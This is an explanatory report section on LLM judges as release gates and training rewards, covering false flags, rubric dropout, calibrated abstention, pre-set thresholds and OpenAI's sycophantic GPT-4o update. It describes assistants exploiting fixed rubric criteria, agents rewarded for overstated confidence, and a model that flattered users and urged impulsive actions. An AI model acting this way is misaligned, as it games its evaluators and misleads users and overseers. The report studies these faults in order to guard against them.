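Automatic rejection is a very large penalty for a detected falsehood, so by the earlier penalty calculation, hedging is worthwhile even when the judge detects few errors. It also means that one false alarm can reject an accurate report. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true claims, independently of one another, a report with 100 true claims has a 63% chance of rejection, and longer reports have a higher one. The developer can reduce these wrongful rejections by having a person or a separate check confirm each flag before it counts.

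The best evidence for rubrics of this kind comes from Qin and colleagues, who found that none of 45 hard tasks rewarded a dishonest answer once the rubric stated what an honest one had to acknowledge. Each task was a single question with a small set of documents, and nobody trained a model on the rubrics. There seems to be no published test of whether giving credit for disclosed gaps makes long reports more honest once developers select or train on the score. Writing such rubrics also takes expert time for every question.

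### MagicSchool's reduction in false flags

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 LLM judges that each look for one fault, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Their flags inform launch checks and analysts' reviews, but so many were false alarms that the analysts could not find the real failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that a second model reviewed 140,000 flagged failures from six months of use and did not confirm 94% of them.

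The team chose a suitable judge model for each fault and rewrote the rubrics to fail outputs only for clear, material faults. For most of the judges, it also began flagging an output only if three to five runs of the same judge all failed it. The runs stop once one passes the output, so most good outputs need only one run.

On 2,482 invented test cases, false flags fell from 3,978 to 45 and correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%.

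These figures overstate what another developer should expect. The team chose its settings using the same test cases, and it checked the flags differently before and after the changes. Fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier flags, while people reviewed all 88 of the later ones. Some of the improvement came from redefining failure. The judge for shallow reasoning flagged 55% of the cases at first, but only 0.12% once the rubric required the fault to be unambiguous and dominate the response.

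The evidence on missed failures is narrower still. Together, the 21 judges caught all 570 invented cases, but the team had designed each case to be an unmistakable violation. Some judges had only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues state that the result does not cover moderate or borderline failures. Requiring unanimous flags would add the most misses among those failures. If a judge catches 70% of bad reports and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, three independent runs would all flag only 34% of the bad reports and about 0.01% of the good ones. Runs of one model tend to agree, so in practice both rates would fall by less.

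A rule that counts a fault only when it dominates the response would also be wrong for accuracy, because one false figure can make a report unusable. MagicSchool did not apply that rule to its factual-error judge.

A gate needs a fixed judge version. When the vendor upgraded the model behind the same factual-error judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day, and the team spent time confirming that the product had not changed.

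### Dropping criteria at random during training

An assistant trained on a rubric with fixed criteria can learn to exploit them. For example, if the rubric always rewards good organisation, the assistant can open every answer with the same bulleted summary. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest.

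All the answers to a question in one step lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. On average, the method leaves the relative advantage of each answer unchanged, but it adds noise. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, the variance of an answer's advantage before scaling is

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is how far the answer's mark on it differs from the group's average. The noise is largest for an answer that owes its lead to one heavy criterion and smallest for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the method works, and they have not established that it is the cause.

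Two judges graded the model every 20 steps on questions outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, supplied the reference score. The table shows the reference scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late average | Science: best score | Science: late average |
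|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a far better model than continuing to train with dropout, but a developer needs the expensive reference judge to find the peak.

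The share of criteria that the training judge credited and the reference judge rejected fell from 37% to 30% in science and from 40% to 37% in medicine. With the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria did not raise the reference score. Each setting had a single run, and the reference judge is itself a language model.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria reward good organisation and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block removes the requirement 50% of the time, and this improved the results further at every model size. Neither form of the method needs extra judge calls. But random removal can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, so if nothing in the rubric penalises false claims, it won't make the model avoid them.

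### A separate judge for the gate

Using a reference judge to decide when to stop training counts as using it in development, so the gate needs a different judge that nobody has used to train, revise or choose versions, preferably one from a different model family. This judge should return only pass or fail for the whole version, because detailed comments would help developers fit the next version to that judge.

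Wahi keeps some test cases hidden in the same way. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for revision and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. A hidden set has to be much larger to show that a gain is real.

A separate judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the development judge. Suppose developers revise the report-writing assistant until the development judge passes nearly everything, and 15% of the reports are still bad. The development judge misses almost all of these. If the gate judge's mistakes are unrelated to the development judge's, it catches its usual 70% of the bad reports, flags 14.75% of all reports and blocks the version. If it makes most of the same mistakes, it might catch only 20% of the bad reports. It would then flag 7.25%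 of all reports, which is below the 9.4% threshold, and the version would pass.

An ordinary calibration set would show a catch rate of 70% in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to measure the gate judge's catch rate on bad reports that the development judge passed. People have to find those reports, which takes a lot of work, but without them the developer doesn't know how much protection the separate judge adds.

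In Zhou's experiment, training against one judge also led judges from other families to accept wrong answers more often. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem in their revision tests by scoring the results with automatic checks instead of a judge.

### Abstaining and escalating to people

A judge can also leave uncertain cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a procedure that limits how often the remaining verdicts are wrong.

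1. The judge gives a verdict, and the software computes its uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible verdicts.
2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the software searches the web, and the judge decides again with the results.
4. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the new verdict stands. If not, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

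The developer sets both thresholds using cases with known answers. Suppose 200 verdicts in the calibration set fall below the thresholds and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 8.4% with 95% confidence, so the thresholds are acceptable if the developer's limit is 10%.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be independent draws from the same source. A new version of the assistant breaks this assumption if it makes different kinds of errors. The developer must also fix the thresholds before looking at the calibration results, or correct for having tried many. Badshah and colleagues searched many threshold pairs and did not correct for this in their main results. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration, but individual calibrations could still have exceeded it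 more than 5% of the time.

The drawback is that some cases are left without a verdict. For three sets of factual questions, this table gives the share of Llama 3.1 70B's answers that received a verdict from one judge, Qwen3-14B.

| Limit on wrong verdicts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 46% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 100% | 51% | 53% |

If the report judge did as well as this judge did on HotpotQA with a 10% limit, people would still have to grade 186 of the 200 test reports. The study did not send the undecided cases to human reviewers. With a 20% limit, web search raised the share of Natural Questions cases that one judge decided from 7% to 82%.

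A release gate also needs a limit on the share of bad reports that the judge passes, but the guarantee only limits how often the judge's verdicts are wrong. If 5% of reports are bad, a judge that confidently passes everything is wrong only 5% of the time, so it meets a 10% limit without abstaining. To limit the share of bad reports that pass, the developer has to calibrate the judge on bad reports alone. If the judge catches all of 29 randomly chosen bad reports, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 10% of them in general.

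Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, set a limit on false accepts directly. Their system answers questions about Bangladeshi labour law and releases a claim only if its trust score reaches a threshold τ. They choose the smallest τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled calibration claims, R(τ) is the false-accept rate among them and α is the limit. With 100 claims and a limit of 10%, the calibration set may contain at most nine false accepts. If no threshold qualifies, the system rejects every claim. The measured false-accept rate was 8.1%, within the 10% limit.

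This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and assumes that new claims resemble the old ones. The trust score also rewards agents for overstating their confidence. It gives a weight of 0.35 to whether the cited passages exist, 0.25 to whether the quotations are exact, 0.20 to how the system found the passages and 0.20 to the confidence that the claim's author reports. With the same evidence, an agent that honestly reports a confidence of 0.5 therefore scores 0.1 lower than one that reports complete certainty.

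A developer can also choose cases for review without relying on the judge's uncertainty, for example by using a classifier to detect false success. When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. People should read some randomly chosen reports as well, because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

### Fresh labels, fixed thresholds and a log of attempts

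Human raters should grade a fresh random sample of each candidate version's reports, because only new labels can show whether the judge's error rates still hold. This is the most expensive remedy and the hardest to game, but it still depends on raters opening the sources.

The developer should fix the threshold, the sample size, the judge's version and the definition of a bad report before seeing any results. Kumar and colleagues did something similar when they recorded 83 testable predictions in files they could not later change without detection. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met the bar they had set. If they had chosen the bar afterwards, they could have counted many of the others as successes. A team that has worked for months on the version being judged has a stronger motive to set the bar after seeing the results.

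The threshold must also account for repeated attempts, which requires a log of every version submitted, including failures. Suppose the developer permits ten attempts and wants to keep the total risk of passing a version at the 10% limit to 5%. Dividing that risk equally allows 0.5% per attempt, which raises the factor in the earlier threshold formula from 1.645 to 2.576. With the example judge, a version must then have fewer than 8.2% of its reports flagged instead of 9.4%. A version with 5% bad reports would pass slightly less than half the time, down from 81%.

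Human labels alone would again do better. With 400 fresh human grades per attempt and the same allowance, a version would pass if people rejected no more than 24 reports. A version with 5% bad reports would pass about 85% of the time.

### The human veto and OpenAI's sycophancy release

All these remedies test only for faults that somebody has thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

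OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it launched a model update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

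The episode isn't evidence that an LLM judge failed. The trial's signals came from users, including their thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, and the warnings also came from people. Neither post states whether a language model graded any of the offline evaluations.

In one OpenAI update, user approval served as a proxy for quality in both training and testing. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial then measured approval from users of the same product. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in that trial. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

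Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 model update, describes using LLM graders to check for disallowed content. For GPT-5 itself, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward, according to the system card as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. That may well have reduced sycophancy, but a score used in training can't also be independent evidence that the problem is gone.

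A developer cannot tell from one release how often testers' doubts are justified, and a vague objection could delay a good version for weeks. The developer can limit the delay by treating an objection as a temporary hold. For the report-writing assistant, a few experts could read 20 reports alongside their sources before each launch. If something seemed wrong, they would note which passages troubled them, and the release would wait until someone had checked a larger sample for the same fault.
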